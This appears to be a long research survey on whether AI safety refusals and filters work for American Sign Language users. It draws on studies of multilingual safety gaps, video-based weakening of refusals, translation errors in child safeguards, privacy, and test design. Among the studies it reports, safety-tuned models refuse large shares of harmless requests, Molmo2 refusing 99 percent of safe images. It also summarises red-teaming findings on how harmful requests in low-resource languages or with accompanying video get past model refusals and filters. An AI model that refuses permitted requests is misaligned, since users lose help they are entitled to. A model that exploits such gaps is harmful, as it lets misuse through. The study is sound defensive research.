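*Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) uses the term "safety-by-failure" for cases where a model gives few harmful answers only because it doesn't understand the requests.

Researchers gave plainly worded harmful requests to models that accept both text and images. One was PALO, which its developers had adapted to ten languages late in training. PALO gave unsafe answers to only 6 percent of the requests in Bengali and 4 percent in Urdu, far fewer than in English, Spanish or French. But it also rarely refused requests in Bengali or Urdu. Instead, it often described things that weren't in the picture or repeated filler text.

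Qwen3-VL, whose developers used many languages throughout its training, showed the reverse of PALO's pattern, giving unsafe answers to 3 percent of requests in English, 13 percent in Hindi and 16 percent in Bengali. The two models differ in many ways, so comprehension may not explain the whole contrast. PALO's low refusal rates are stronger evidence, because they show that it wasn't recognising and rejecting the requests.

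Malik and colleagues also put the requests inside the images as written words, which is a little closer to signing because the model has to get the language from the picture. PALO again gave almost no unsafe answers and almost no refusals when the words were in Bengali, Hindi or Urdu. A video model could likewise look safe because it can't follow ASL.

The problem also turned up in Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *AFRIGUARD*, a study of ten African languages and English. Annotators from the countries concerned checked the scenarios, the requests and their translations. The researchers then had another AI model score the replies separately for safety and for quality of language, out of 100:

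| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

Many of the weaker replies failed to help only because they were incomplete or made no sense. Azime and colleagues call this "incidental non-assistance" and warn that it can be mistaken for refusal.

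GPT-5.6 Luna, in the top row, is the best evidence that the gap can nearly close. It lost only two points on safety in the African languages, while Llama lost 44. OpenAI also made the scoring model, which may have raised GPT-5.6 Luna's score. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-5.6 Luna on safety examples in these languages, in which case the score would reflect more than transfer from English.

### Filters in other languages

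Safety filters show a similar gap between English and other languages. In *PolyGuard*, Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) tested several text filters on MultiJail, a collection of harmful requests in English and other languages. MD Judge, a filter trained mainly on English, had an F1 score of 91 in English and 38 in the other languages.

PolyGuard, the filter that Kumar and colleagues built, scored 94 in English and 86 in the other languages. They trained it on 1.91 million examples in 17 languages. About 1.47 million came from an English safety collection that they machine-translated, and the rest were real conversations with AI systems. When people checked a sample, their safety labels for the English originals and the translations agreed closely. For these languages, a developer can machine-translate English safety data without losing much of what makes a request harmful.

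On the newer AfriGuard requests, nearly half of the specialised filters had an F1 of about 53 or less in the African languages, and general-purpose models usually did better. Llama Guard and WildGuard mostly missed harmful requests, while most of the other filters tended to flag harmless ones. Speakers of the same language could therefore get too little protection from one assistant and have too many harmless requests blocked by another.

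Azime and colleagues also trained a small classifier on examples in English and African languages, and it performed about as well as models up to 30 times its size. Like PolyGuard's results, this result suggests that the shortage of suitable data causes much of the gap.

### What happens when video is added

Adding video can weaken refusals even when the user's words stay in English. *From Evaluation to Defense* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 video models on harmful typed questions, first with a harmful video accompanying each question, then without. It measured the defence rate, the share of replies that were either harmless or refusals.

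The rate was lower with video for every model, with an average relative drop of 34.2 percent. The average rate fell from about 70 to 47 percent, or 23 percentage points. GPT-4o's rate fell from 98 to 73 percent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 99.5 to 87 percent. Some questions may make little sense without the video, which would inflate the scores without video.

Sun and colleagues conclude that harmful content in the video matters more than the number of frames. When they stretched still images into videos, sampling anywhere from one to 60 frames made little difference. Footage of a signer in a plain room is harmless, so their results for harmless videos are more relevant to signing. VideoLLaMA3-7B had a defence rate of 88 percent on one set of harmful questions asked without video, and 31 percent when the same questions came with harmful videos. On a separate set of harmful questions with harmless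 videos, its rate was 35 percent. The comparison is rough because the two sets use different questions, but for this model most of the drop seems to occur with any video, even a harmless one.

Sun and colleagues raised a smaller VideoLLaMA3 model's safety score from 18 to 89.5 percent by training it on videos paired with questions and safe answers. The trained model also refused 13 percent of harmless questions, up from less than 1 percent.

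In *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) computed a refusal direction from typed requests alone, without unsafe images or video. They then strengthened it while models processed unsafe videos paired with innocent-sounding questions. Qwen3-VL's refusals rose from 29 to 88 percent, which suggests that the model already linked unsafe video to what it had learned to refuse in text, but too weakly to trigger a refusal. The method worked less well on InternVL 3.5, whose refusals rose only from 5 to 12 percent.

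It also needed a correction, because images tended to push the activations toward refusal whether or not they showed anything harmful. Without the correction, the model Molmo2 refused 99 percent of safe images. D'Incà and colleagues estimated this push from randomly coloured images and subtracted it, which reduced refusals of safe images to 7 percent.

### How far these results apply to ASL

The evidence supports two conclusions about ASL. First, a good result in English doesn't show that a model or filter will work on signing, since models and filters with good English results did much worse in other written languages. Second, a model that gives few harmful answers to signed requests may have failed to understand them rather than refused them. Neither conclusion assumes that ASL behaves like any particular written language.

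How well refusals will carry over to ASL is hard to predict. Like Bashkir and Twi, ASL has very little safety data, but models learn those two languages from text, as they do English. They receive ASL as video, which most filters treat as a scene rather than as language, so refusals could carry over less well to ASL than to Bashkir or Twi.

Refusals learned in English might also carry over to ASL, because developers usually teach models ASL by pairing videos with English translations, which may tie each signed sentence closely to its English meaning. Nobody appears to have measured whether this happens. Results for ASL could resemble either the 92 percent for Tajik or the two-point gap for GPT-5.6 Luna, and there is no good basis for predicting which.

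The video results are an analogy too. In those experiments, the user typed the question, and the video showed something harmful or gave the question its setting. In a signed request, the video contains the question. A model might associate refusal with images of violence but not with a signed sentence about violence. The correction that D'Incà and colleagues used might not suit signing either. If footage of someone signing itself pushed a model toward refusal, coloured images wouldn't reveal it, and strengthening the refusal direction could block ordinary signed questions.

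The remedy that worked for written languages is also harder to apply to ASL. Kumar and colleagues could translate English safety data into 16 other languages with software, but ASL has no widely used written form, so someone has to sign the examples or software has to generate the signing.

PolyGuard's translated data contains nearly 90,000 examples per language. Signing that many single sentences at the pace of the interpreters who recorded the FLEURS-ASL benchmark would produce about 390 hours of video and take around 2,000 hours of preparation. Many of the examples are longer than a sentence, so the actual totals would be higher. A large company could afford this, but the signers would have to perform a great deal of disturbing material on camera. Using a signing avatar would spare them, but if the avatar left out a negating headshake, a harmless sentence could become harmful and still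 keep its original label.

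## Missed distress and wrongful blocks among Deaf users

Poor coverage of ASL can let misuse through and can also harm signers. A safety check that misreads a signer may offer no help to someone in danger, or may block or report someone who did nothing wrong. There appear to be no published counts of how often either happens when people sign to an assistant.

Some people turn to chatbots when they are in serious distress. In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, Varadarajan (2026) surveyed 202 adults who had recently struggled with their mental health and had used AI for emotional support. Participants who had thought about suicide in the past year reported more reliance on AI, and more AI behavior that facilitated harm, than the others did. The survey did not focus on Deaf people, so it can't show how many signers would turn to an assistant in a crisis.

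### A planned audit of children's safeguards

The closest study of this problem, *Not What a Child Expressed*, proposes an audit but reports no results. Memon and colleagues plan to follow a signed message as it is automatically translated and passed to a text-based safeguard, then record whether the safeguard allows the message, asks for clarification, warns the user, offers support, flags the message or escalates it.

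The first safeguard in question is the protection built into assistants for children, such as the extra content filters that Google applies to minors' Gemini accounts. The second is software that looks for grooming, in which an adult gradually wins a child's trust to abuse them. Commercial grooming classifiers label chat messages for signs such as requests for personal information or plans to meet offline, and attach confidence scores that help human reviewers decide what to look at first.

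Memon and colleagues base their list of likely failures on the impact report that Google DeepMind and its advisory committee wrote about SL2T. They say the report records missed facial and head grammar, text that nobody signed, guessed expansions of fingerspelled names, and phrases the model completed too early. From these and other weaknesses, they derive seven ways a translation could mislead a safeguard. It could reverse a refusal, swap the victim and the person responsible, lose someone's age or identity, soften a threat or a demand for secrecy, lose urgency, omit earlier context, or add something a child never signed.

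The audit would use 24 to 36 invented scenarios on six themes, including grooming, threats, distress and telling a trusted adult. The researchers favour pairs that differ in one detail, such as "I want to send it" and "I do not want to send it". An adult Deaf signer would sign each scenario once, and the same safeguard would then receive four English versions of it:

- a reference translation by Deaf bilingual experts and qualified interpreters
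- a version from a professional interpreter
- the automatic translation that an ordinary user would get
- a version from an interface that asks the signer about details it is unsure of.

Because the safeguard stays the same, any difference between its decisions must come from the translation. Deaf and safeguarding advisers would list the acceptable responses to each scenario before seeing any output. The researchers would attribute a failure to the safeguard if it responded badly even to the reference translation, and to the automatic translation if it responded badly only to that version.

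A made-up case illustrates the scoring. A child signs that a man from an online game keeps asking for their home address and has told them to keep it secret. The child doesn't want to tell him and asks what to do.

| | Reference | Interpreter | Automatic translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wants secrecy | The man | The man | Unclear ("It is our secret") |
| Whether the child wants to tell him | No | No | Yes |
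| Whether the child asks for help | Yes | Yes | No |
| Important details kept, out of nine | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Word overlap with the reference, out of 1 | – | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Safeguard's decision | Offer support | Offer support | Warn the child |

As with BLEU, counting shared words gives the translation that reversed the child's meaning a higher score than the interpreter's faithful paraphrase.

The fourth version comes from an interface that compares the translation system's most likely outputs, such as the top five. It flags a detail if those outputs differ on it, or if the system assigns a low probability to the words that express it. In the example, the interface prompts the child to say whether they want to tell the man. The child's answer corrects the translation, and the safeguard offers support. But the interface doesn't flag the error about secrecy, which remains.

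All of this illustrates how the scoring would work and doesn't measure any real system's performance. The first audit would use Auslan, the sign language of Australia's Deaf community, and probably a research translation model, so its results wouldn't apply directly to ASL or SL2T. Adults would play the children's parts to avoid asking children to act out abuse, so the audit wouldn't test how well the system translates children's signing. SL2T's developers neither trained nor formally evaluated it on signers under 18.

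The planned audit also covers only 36 scenarios. Even if automatic translation changed none of the decisions, the true error rate for similar messages could still be as high as about 8 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. The audit is therefore better suited to identifying kinds of error than to measuring how common they are.

### When a disclosure becomes ordinary English

Suppose a teenager opens Gemini, switches the keyboard to sign-to-text, and signs HOME I SAFE, shaking her head during the last two signs. She means "I'm not safe at home." If SL2T misses the headshake, the English text is "I'm safe at home."

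A filter on the request would have nothing to flag in such a reassuring sentence. The assistant would get the same sentence and might reply that it was glad to hear it, and a filter on the answer would then approve the friendly reply. One translation error would defeat all three checks, and a human reviewer would have only the English text because the video would already have been discarded.

Small translation errors can also add up over a conversation. Memon and colleagues point out that grooming is gradual, so a classifier may have to combine weak signals from many messages. Suppose it raises an alert at 10 points, and five accurately translated messages would score 2.5 each, or 12.5 in total. If the translation softened each message enough to remove a quarter of its points, the total would be about 9.4 and the classifier would not raise an alert.

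If an assistant missed a child's disclosure of abuse and replied cheerfully, the child might not try again. The assistant would also fail to suggest a service that could help, such as Childline, a British helpline that offers children counselling through a human interpreter of British Sign Language (BSL).

### When a harmless sentence looks alarming

The opposite error can happen when someone quotes another person. A boy might sign, "My brother saw I'd eaten his cake and said, 'I'm going to kill you!'" He would show that the threat was his brother's, and a joke, by turning his shoulders and copying his brother's expression. If the translation missed the change of speaker, the English might be "My brother saw I'd eaten his cake. I'm going to kill you." A filter could easily treat that as a threat from the boy.

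Some translation errors could cause both kinds of harm. If the translation reversed the direction of a verb, "My neighbour keeps threatening me" could become "I keep threatening my neighbour." The filter might then treat a user who needs help as a threat.

If a filter wrongly flags a signed request and the assistant refuses to answer, the user can sign the request again or type it. A report to a human reviewer, a parent or the police is much harder to undo, because the user would have to explain what they had signed, probably in written English and without a recording to prove it.

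No published case shows a sign translation error leading to a report against an innocent user, and Memon and colleagues don't claim that one has happened. People have made a similar mistake, though. GOOD's *How to talk to police if you are deaf* describes a 2014 case in California in which police mistook a deaf man's signing for aggressive gestures, then tasered and beat him. A video filter trained to detect violence but not language might also misjudge fast or emphatic signing, though this case can't show how often that would happen.

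### Asking signers to check the English

SL2T lets users correct its English before they send it. Memon and colleagues cite an acknowledgment in the impact report that this safeguard "presumes that the user possesses functional English literacy".

Many Deaf adults can make these corrections. *Social App Accessibility for Deaf Signers* (Mack and Bragg, 2020) found that Deaf signers shared more in written English than in any other form on social media, although they wanted to share in sign language. But people who can write a post may still miss subtle translation errors, and Google DeepMind says that deaf people vary greatly in how well they read and write.

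Part of this variation goes back to early childhood. Atwell, Bragg and colleagues (2025), in *Nothing about us without us*, cite research suggesting that people with greater hearing loss may have more difficulty with written language because they had too little access to any language when they were young. The US Institute of Education Sciences, describing a project to develop ASL tests for deaf children, notes earlier research in which knowledge of ASL predicted English reading skills. A child who has had little chance to learn ASL may therefore have both signing that is harder to translate and English that is harder to check.

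Even a child who reads fairly well could miss the errors in Memon and colleagues' example. The child would have to notice that "He said" is missing before "it is our secret", which makes the man's demand seem like something the two of them agreed on. An adult in a hurry might miss that, and a frightened child is even less likely to check the text carefully.

The proposed interface would ask the user a question, which works better than expecting them to find the mistake. But a question in written English still requires them to read. A signed question would help more children if the system could sign it reliably.

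Developers may also mistakenly treat a message as accurate because the user approved it. For a child who can't read the English well, tapping "send" is poor evidence that the text is right.

### Whether signed video passes filters "untouched"

Memon and colleagues also make the broader claim that signing that never becomes text, as in a video call, a clip or a message from an avatar, "passes text, image and audio moderation untouched". They argue this from how moderation works, without measuring it or citing a test. Their next sentence cites research in which Deaf and hard-of-hearing adults said that moderation served their content poorly, but that is evidence about users' experiences rather than what filters detect.

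The argument holds for text filters, and for audio filters if the video is silent. It is too strong for image filters, which can still react to visible harm in the same picture.

Viewers can also report signed videos. *Facebook removes vlog by Deaf man*, a report by the Deaf news outlet The Daily Moth, describes a man who posted a video that included a clip of a burning pride flag. Another Deaf man said he had reported the video for promoting graphic violence, and showed a message from Facebook confirming that it had removed the video for breaking its rules. The Daily Moth doesn't say whether Facebook's reviewers understood any of the signing. A private conversation with an assistant has no other viewers who could report a problem.

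A more defensible version of the claim, though still an inference, is that most moderation doesn't read the language in a signed video.

### What Deaf people and organisations ask for

Deaf people's views on sign language technology are mixed but lean favourable. Atwell and colleagues surveyed 42 people (21 Deaf, 12 hard of hearing and nine hearing) between June 2024 and May 2025. Of the 33 Deaf and hard-of-hearing respondents, 21 said that such technology should be developed, 11 chose "other", often to give conditional support, and one said no. Over 80 percent saw more available services as a possible benefit. Several respondents described difficulty getting an interpreter, which is one reason a person might sign to a machine.

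Deaf respondents' most common concerns were that hearing people would make money from sign language technology (81 percent) and that few deaf people would lead or contribute to it (71 percent), while 52 percent chose poor performance. In the written answers, however, respondents raised accuracy most often. One person who had never used the technology distrusted it because automatic captions were so often wrong.

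These percentages come from a very small sample. The researchers contacted more than 120 people and organisations in 35 countries and posted in 39 Facebook groups, but the survey was in writing, which may have discouraged some of the people who would find it hardest to check English. All the researchers were hearing. They asked about sign language technology in general, so the results don't show what Deaf people think of safety filters.

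The organisations' statements also deal mainly with translation and signing avatars, but many of their demands apply to filters. In Gallaudet University's *ASL and AI tools*, the linguistics department asks developers to train systems on video of deaf signers from diverse communities, and not to rely on hearing interpreters or ASL learners. It also wants deaf people involved from the first design decisions to the finished product. For a safety filter, that would mean Deaf people help decide which messages it treats as dangerous, as well as testing it afterwards.

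Google's approach partly conflicts with this advice. Google DeepMind involved Deaf people in developing SL2T, from the original idea to user studies, but it also trained the model on signers of varying proficiency. It says that training on varied languages, dialects and proficiency levels improved the results. Gallaudet's linguists are concerned that recordings of learners misrepresent ASL to a model. Both could be right, because learners' signing might improve a model's average performance and still make it worse at reading some fluent signers.

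Two organisations say human interpreters are important when a mistake could do serious harm. Venade (2025), in *Sign Language in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the European Union of the Deaf, sets out a right to human interpretation and opposes imposing AI as a substitute in areas such as health, education and justice. The British Deaf Association (2025) neither supports nor opposes AI for BSL in principle, but warns in its discussion paper that errors in healthcare, legal or emergency settings could cause life-threatening misunderstandings.

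The association also says that an interpreter takes an active part in a conversation and must ask for clarification when something is unclear. A deaf contributor to the paper wondered whether an AI interpreter could answer questions. An assistant should also ask for clarification before it replies if a signed message might mean either "I'm safe" or "I'm not safe".

Both organisations want a way to correct mistakes. Venade calls for complaints, remedies and human intervention to be available in national sign languages. In the United States, that would let an ASL signer contest a block without writing an appeal in English. The British Deaf Association asks who is liable for an AI mistranslation, and how deaf people can understand and challenge unsafe systems, but leaves both questions open. If different companies translate the signing and run the filter, each could blame the other.

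The Coalition for Sign Language Equity in Technology, a US group that includes Deaf organisations and universities, wants standards that promote "functional equivalence" for people who sign, and argued for them in a presentation on AI interpreting (Co-SET, 2024). Applied to an assistant, functional equivalence would mean that signers get help in a crisis, and avoid wrongful blocks, about as reliably as people who type.

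### Privacy and the case for monitoring

Better monitoring could catch more disclosures, but signers would lose more privacy than people who type. A reviewer can read a typed message without learning who wrote it, but would see a signer's face and body. As Venade explains, signing is much easier to identify than writing and much harder to anonymize. Blurring the face to hide the signer's identity would remove some of the grammar.

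Venade's report calls facial expressions biometric, meaning they can identify a person. It says consent to collect them must be informed, freely given and revocable, and that developers should delete or anonymise recordings on request where technically possible. These principles cover AI training data, but storing recordings for safety reviews would raise the same concerns. Memon and colleagues also call sign video sensitive biometric data, and in their own audit they want to keep as little of it as possible, restrict access and set deletion dates.

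SL2T avoids part of the problem by sending landmarks to Google's server instead of video. A reviewer with only these coordinates wouldn't see the user's room, clothes or skin. But the coordinates trace the shape and movement of the face and hands, so they might identify some people. They also preserve much of what the person signed, and anyone who obtained them could try to translate it. Landmarks offer no protection when a user shows video directly to an assistant.

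The argument for monitoring starts from fairness. Text filters already check what other users type, and a Deaf child needs as much protection as a hearing child. If assistants left signing unchecked to protect privacy, signers would have more privacy but be less safe, and few of them would have had a say in that decision.

How much monitoring intrudes on privacy depends largely on what happens after an alert. Suppose children send 10,000 signed messages, of which 10 disclose danger, and a detector catches 80 percent of those while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the rest. It would raise about 108 alerts, of which only eight would be correct. If a reviewer watched the video behind every alert, they would see about 100 harmless recordings. If each alert instead led the assistant to ask a question or offer support, nobody would have to watch the videos. The small on-device detectors that Memon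 and colleagues suggest could work this way, without the video leaving the phone.

A gentle response could help a child who was reaching out, but it wouldn't stop an adult who was using the assistant to harm someone. Consent can't settle every case either, because a person planning harm could refuse to be monitored. A parent might have to consent for a child, and an alert sent to that parent could reach the person the child was afraid of.

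Discarding the video also deprives the signer of the best evidence against a wrongful block. The phone could instead keep the latest clip for a short time and let the user decide whether to send it with an appeal. This would avoid a central archive of signers' faces, but anyone who could unlock the phone could watch the clip, which could be dangerous for a child who had just signed that home wasn't safe.

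## How coverage could be tested and improved

To find out how often these errors happen, researchers would need a set of requests, each in both written English and ASL. They could send both versions to an assistant and compare what its safety checks catch. The set would need harmless requests as well as harmful ones, because otherwise a filter that blocked everything would get a perfect score.

### Building the test set

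The FLEURS-ASL benchmark is a useful model because Deaf interpreters signed it, but its sentences come from written articles rather than requests to an assistant. For a safety test, writers could draft half the requests in English for fluent Deaf signers to translate, and other Deaf signers could compose the rest directly in ASL. If every request began in English, the signing might follow English too closely and be unusually easy for a machine. A second signer would translate each ASL version back into English without seeing the original, and the team would drop any request whose meaning had changed.

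Several people should sign each request, sometimes with both hands free and sometimes while holding a phone. Advisers would agree on acceptable responses before anyone saw the results, as in the audit that Memon and colleagues plan.

Some requests should come in pairs that differ in only one feature of the signing:

| What differs | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Raised brows | "If my dad drinks, I leave the house." | "My dad drank, and I left the house." |
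| Headshake | "My roommate is breathing." | "My roommate isn't breathing." |
| Direction of the verb | "My classmates tease me." | "I tease my classmates." |
| Depicting sign | "My friend is standing in the middle of the roof." | "My friend is standing at the edge of the roof." |

A pair of test sentences should count as correct only if the assistant handles both versions properly. When the versions differ only in a headshake that negates one of them, a system that always missed the headshake could still get half of the sentences right, but it would get none of the pairs right. The signers would also have to find both versions natural, since many people would add a sign such as NOT to the negated one.

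The harmful requests should stay unpublished, because publishing them would spread harmful material and show people which signed requests get through. Developers might also train on them, deliberately or by accident, and a model could then learn to refuse those exact requests without becoming safer in general. An independent organisation could hold the test set and publish the method, the harmless requests and the results. Outsiders couldn't check the harmful requests themselves, so the organisation should let some qualified researchers, including Deaf ones, inspect them under an agreement. Running the test would send the videos to each company's servers, so the companies would have to agree not to keep them or train on them.

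### Why the signers must be new to the system

A system can translate people it trained on fairly well and do much worse with everyone else. Artiaga, Kamila and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sign Language Translation*, measured the difference with three translation models and the German weather forecasts in PHOENIX, which feature nine signers. The standard division of the data puts the same signers in both the training and the test material. The researchers instead trained each model nine times, each time keeping one signer entirely for the test. These are the BLEU-4 scores:

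| Model | Test signers also in training | New signers, average |
|---|---|---|
| GFSLT-VLP | 21.44 | 10.53 |
| GASLT | 15.74 | 10.24 |
| SignCL | 22.74 | 4.18 |

SignCL went from the best model to the worst when tested on new signers. For one of them, it translated nearly every sentence as an announcement of the forecast for Saturday, November 29. A shortage of training data can't explain the whole drop in scores, because GFSLT-VLP scored only 9.19 and 13.95 in the two of nine runs that used more training videos than the standard split.

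Scores also varied widely between signers. GFSLT-VLP scored 3.59 with one new signer and 17.30 with another, although the higher score came from only 47 videos. A safety test with one or two signers could therefore make the same assistant look safe or unsafe largely by chance. Testers should recruit many more signers and report results for each one.

A test needs new sentences as well as new signers. In CSL-Daily, a Chinese Sign Language dataset, different people sign the same sentences, so in most of the runs nearly every test sentence also appeared in the training data. SignCL scored 35 to 69 on the first four new signers, compared with 22.62 on the standard split. Artiaga and colleagues warn that such repetition rewards memorising sentences. A filter could likewise appear to understand a signed threat because it had memorised that sentence.

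Having the same signers in the training and test data inflates results even for the simpler task of detecting whether someone is signing. In *On the Importance of Signer Overlap for Sign Language Detection*, Pal, Huber and colleagues (2023) used face recognition to identify the people in a German collection and found that 89 of the 121 test signers were also in the training data. Their detector was right 89.0 percent of the time for those signers and 85.3 percent for the others. On a collection of YouTube videos, accuracy fell from 89.3 to 83.7 percent when the researchers removed the overlap.

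People outside a company usually can't check whose videos it trained on. They can make overlap between the test and the training data less likely by writing new requests and recruiting signers who have posted little or no signing online.

### A measure of harmful answers

An assistant gives a harmful answer to a signed request only if it understands the request, the input filter misses it, the model doesn't refuse, and the output filter misses the answer. The rate is therefore

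P(understood) × P(input filter misses) × P(model does not refuse) × P(output filter misses).

Each probability after the first covers only the requests that got through the earlier steps. Suppose an assistant receives 1,000 harmful requests as raw video, and its input filter can read only text, so it misses them all. With invented numbers for the other steps, the results would be:

| Step | Chance of getting through | Requests left, poor comprehension | Requests left, good comprehension |
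|---|---|---|---|
| Model understands the request | 0.25 or 0.9 | 250 | 900 |
| Input filter misses it | 1 | 250 | 900 |
| Model does not refuse | 0.3 | 75 | 270 |
| Output filter misses the answer | 0.2 | 15 | 54 |

With comprehension at 0.25, the rate is 0.25 × 1 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.015, or 1.5 percent. If comprehension rises to 0.9 and nothing else changes, the rate becomes 0.054, or 5.4 percent. In both cases, the safety checks stop 94 percent of the harmful requests that the model understands.

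Testers have to follow each request through every step, because multiplying the four rates from separate studies could give the wrong overall rate. An output filter might miss 10 percent of harmful answers overall but 20 percent of those a model gives after failing to refuse, for example because indirect wording gets past both the model and the filter.

Comprehension is the hardest step to measure. A refusal suggests that the model understood something, but a harmless answer could reflect either good judgement or confusion. In a separate conversation, testers could ask the model questions about what the person signed, much as Testa and colleagues do with translations in SLU-2K. They kept only questions that a language model could answer with the original sentence but not without it, which reduced 2,294 draft questions about the German weather forecasts to 1,373.

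The formula assumes that a misunderstood request never produces a harmful answer, but a model that understands only half a sentence may still give one. It also leaves out missed signs of distress and harmless requests that are wrongly blocked, so testers would have to report those separately.

### Comparing English and ASL request by request

Because each request exists in both languages, testers can compare the two results for that request. Suppose the checks catch 285 of 300 harmful requests in English and 240 in ASL:

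| | Caught in ASL | Missed in ASL | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught in English | 235 | 50 | 285 |
| Missed in English | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Total | 240 | 60 | 300 |

Coverage falls from 95 to 80 percent. The checks lose 50 requests that they caught in English and gain five that they missed.

McNemar's test estimates whether chance could explain this. It ignores the 245 requests with the same result in both languages, because they don't favor either one. If the language made no difference, the other 55 should split about evenly between losses and gains. The test measures how far they are from an even split:

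(50 − 5)² / (50 + 5) = 2,025 / 55 ≈ 36.8.

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5 percent of the time, and a value as high as 36.8 less than once in 100 million tests. The gap is 15 percentage points, with a 95 percent margin of error of about 4.5 points.

The calculation treats the 300 pairs as independent. If 40 of the 50 losses came from one signer, the checks might be failing on that person's signing rather than on ASL in general. An assistant can also give different answers to the same request, so testers should run each version more than once.

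The 50 lost requests are the most useful result for a developer. If most of them depend on a headshake, the developer knows what to fix. If they have nothing in common except being on video, the input filter probably isn't receiving the ASL at all.

### What each remedy would change

The remedies act at different points. The next table starts from the 5.4 percent rate above and applies one invented improvement at a time:

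| Remedy | Change | Harmful answers | Help with missed distress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate signing before filtering | Input filter misses 25%, down from 100% | 1.4% | Yes, if the translation is accurate |
| Improve the output filter | Output filter misses 10%, down from 20% | 2.7% | Little |
| Train the input filter on signing | Input filter misses 40%, down from 100% | 2.2% | Yes |
| Ask the user to confirm | None for a user who wants a harmful answer | 5.4% | Yes |
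| Have Deaf moderators review conversations | None before the answer appears | 5.4% | Usually too late for that conversation |

These figures assume that the later steps stay the same. The gains would be smaller if a better input filter mainly caught requests that the model would have refused anyway.

### Detecting signing and translating it first

An assistant that accepts video could check whether the user is signing, translate any signing into English, and run a text filter on the translation before answering. The first step is sign language detection. *Real-Time Multilingual Sign Language Processing* (2024) defines it as deciding, for each frame, whether a person is signing. Working out which sign language it is, or what the signs mean, is a separate task.

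A detector can be small. The one that Pal and colleagues tested on the German collection starts with 137 points on the face, body and hands. It scales them so that the shoulders are always the same distance apart, then calculates how far each point moves between frames. A small neural network makes the decision from these movements and information it retains from earlier frames. *An Open-Source American Sign Language Fingerspell Recognition and Semantic Pose Retrieval Interface* (2024) cites 0.35 to 3.5 milliseconds per frame for a similar detector, or less than a tenth of a second of computing for each second of video at 25 frames per second.

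The accuracy of about 85 percent on new signers is for single frames, and a detector that combined the frames of a whole message would probably do better. Developers could also make the detector very sensitive, because a missed signer gets no input filtering, while a false alarm mostly wastes a translation. If 100 of 100,000 videos contained signing, and the detector found 95 percent of those and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the rest, it would send about 5,100 videos to the translator instead of all 100,000. Only 95 of them would contain signing, so the translator must avoid inventing text from ordinary gestures, a problem that Google DeepMind worked on for SL2T.

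According to research cited in *Toward Signing Activity Projection in Sign Language Interaction* (2026), labeling continuous signing only as signing or not signing is inadequate, and systems also need to find where signs and phrases begin and end. A translator that received only the end of a phrase could miss the raised eyebrows that marked it as a condition.

General-purpose video models might be able to detect signing even if they can't understand it. In *Seeing, Signing, and Saying*, Yazdani, Hamidullah and colleagues (2025) prompted a small open model to find TikTok videos of someone signing with their face visible. The model also extracted any on-screen text, and a second model judged whether the text matched the signing. For ASL, the whole process agreed with a human annotator 82 percent of the time. The study doesn't report a separate score for detection, and the annotator was a hearing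 researcher who wasn't a native signer.

Detecting signing in raw video and translating it into English would let existing filters check it, but translation errors would remain. If the filter received the translation while the assistant used the video, the assistant might understand a harmful request that the translator had turned into a harmless one. Giving the assistant only the translation would prevent this mismatch, but the assistant would lose useful visual details, such as the label on a medicine bottle.

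SL2T shows that translation can work on a phone when the user chooses to use it, but this is not evidence that a detector, translator and filter would work together automatically.

### Checking answers and training on signing

The easiest remedy is to check the assistant's answers, because developers could apply existing English filters to them immediately. This would still miss answers that are harmful only in context, and it would do little for a user whose distress the assistant had misunderstood.

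Training the input filter on signing would address more of the problem. The filter would first have to learn ASL, and the small video model Hu and colleagues trained shows this can be affordable. It would then need signed examples of harmful and harmless requests. The evidence that such safety training would work is indirect, since it comes from filters such as PolyGuard, which learned from translated text.

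The results on signer overlap suggest that if one person signed most of the harmful requests, the filter could learn to flag that person's face or style of movement. Each signer should therefore record both harmful and harmless requests, preferably in the same clothes and room. For a fixed budget, many signers recording a few hundred requests each would probably be better than a handful recording thousands, since the filter has to work for people who aren't in the recordings. Developers could also use the recordings to train the assistant to refuse harmful signed requests, which would lower a different factor in the formula.

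### Asking the user when the translation is uncertain

A system that asked users to confirm every sentence would be tiresome, so it needs a way to tell which translations are doubtful. Hamidullah, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding or Guessing*, developed a score for how much each translated word depends on the video. They calculate how likely the model is to choose the word when it has the correct video, when it has no video, and when it has the wrong one. One part of the score is

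log P(word with correct video) − log P(word without it),

where the second probability is the higher of the other two. Suppose the word "pills" has a probability of 60 percent with the correct video and at most 3 percent otherwise. It is 20 times as likely with the video, so the signing evidently supports it. If "tonight" has a probability of 50 percent with the video and 45 percent without, the model is probably guessing from the rest of the sentence.

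The researchers combine this with measures of how much the model's internal states change when they remove the video. They then average the scores of the lowest-scoring tenth of the words, so that one or two guesses noticeably lower the result even in a long sentence.

They tested the score on German and Chinese signing and measured its success by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen translation with unsupported content gets a higher risk score than one without. Guessing would give 0.5. When they added related measures and the model's confidence in its own words, AUC was 0.87 to 0.96 across two translation systems and both languages. For the system that skips glosses, as SL2T does, confidence alone reached 0.93 and 0.95, and the full combination reached 0.94 and 0.96. A developer might therefore get most of the benefit by checking only the model's confidence, which is much simpler.

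The test counted a translation as faulty if it contained even one unsupported content word, and nearly all translations did. A phone that used the same standard would prompt the user about almost every translation, so it would have to limit its prompts to details that could change a safety decision, such as a number or who threatened whom.

The method also scores only the words in the translation, not missing words, and this weakness matters for ASL. If the translator misses a headshake that means "not" and writes "I'm safe at home", the score could still be reassuring because the video may strongly support "safe" and "home". The interface that Memon and colleagues propose might catch the error by comparing several possible translations, but only if at least one of them contained "not".

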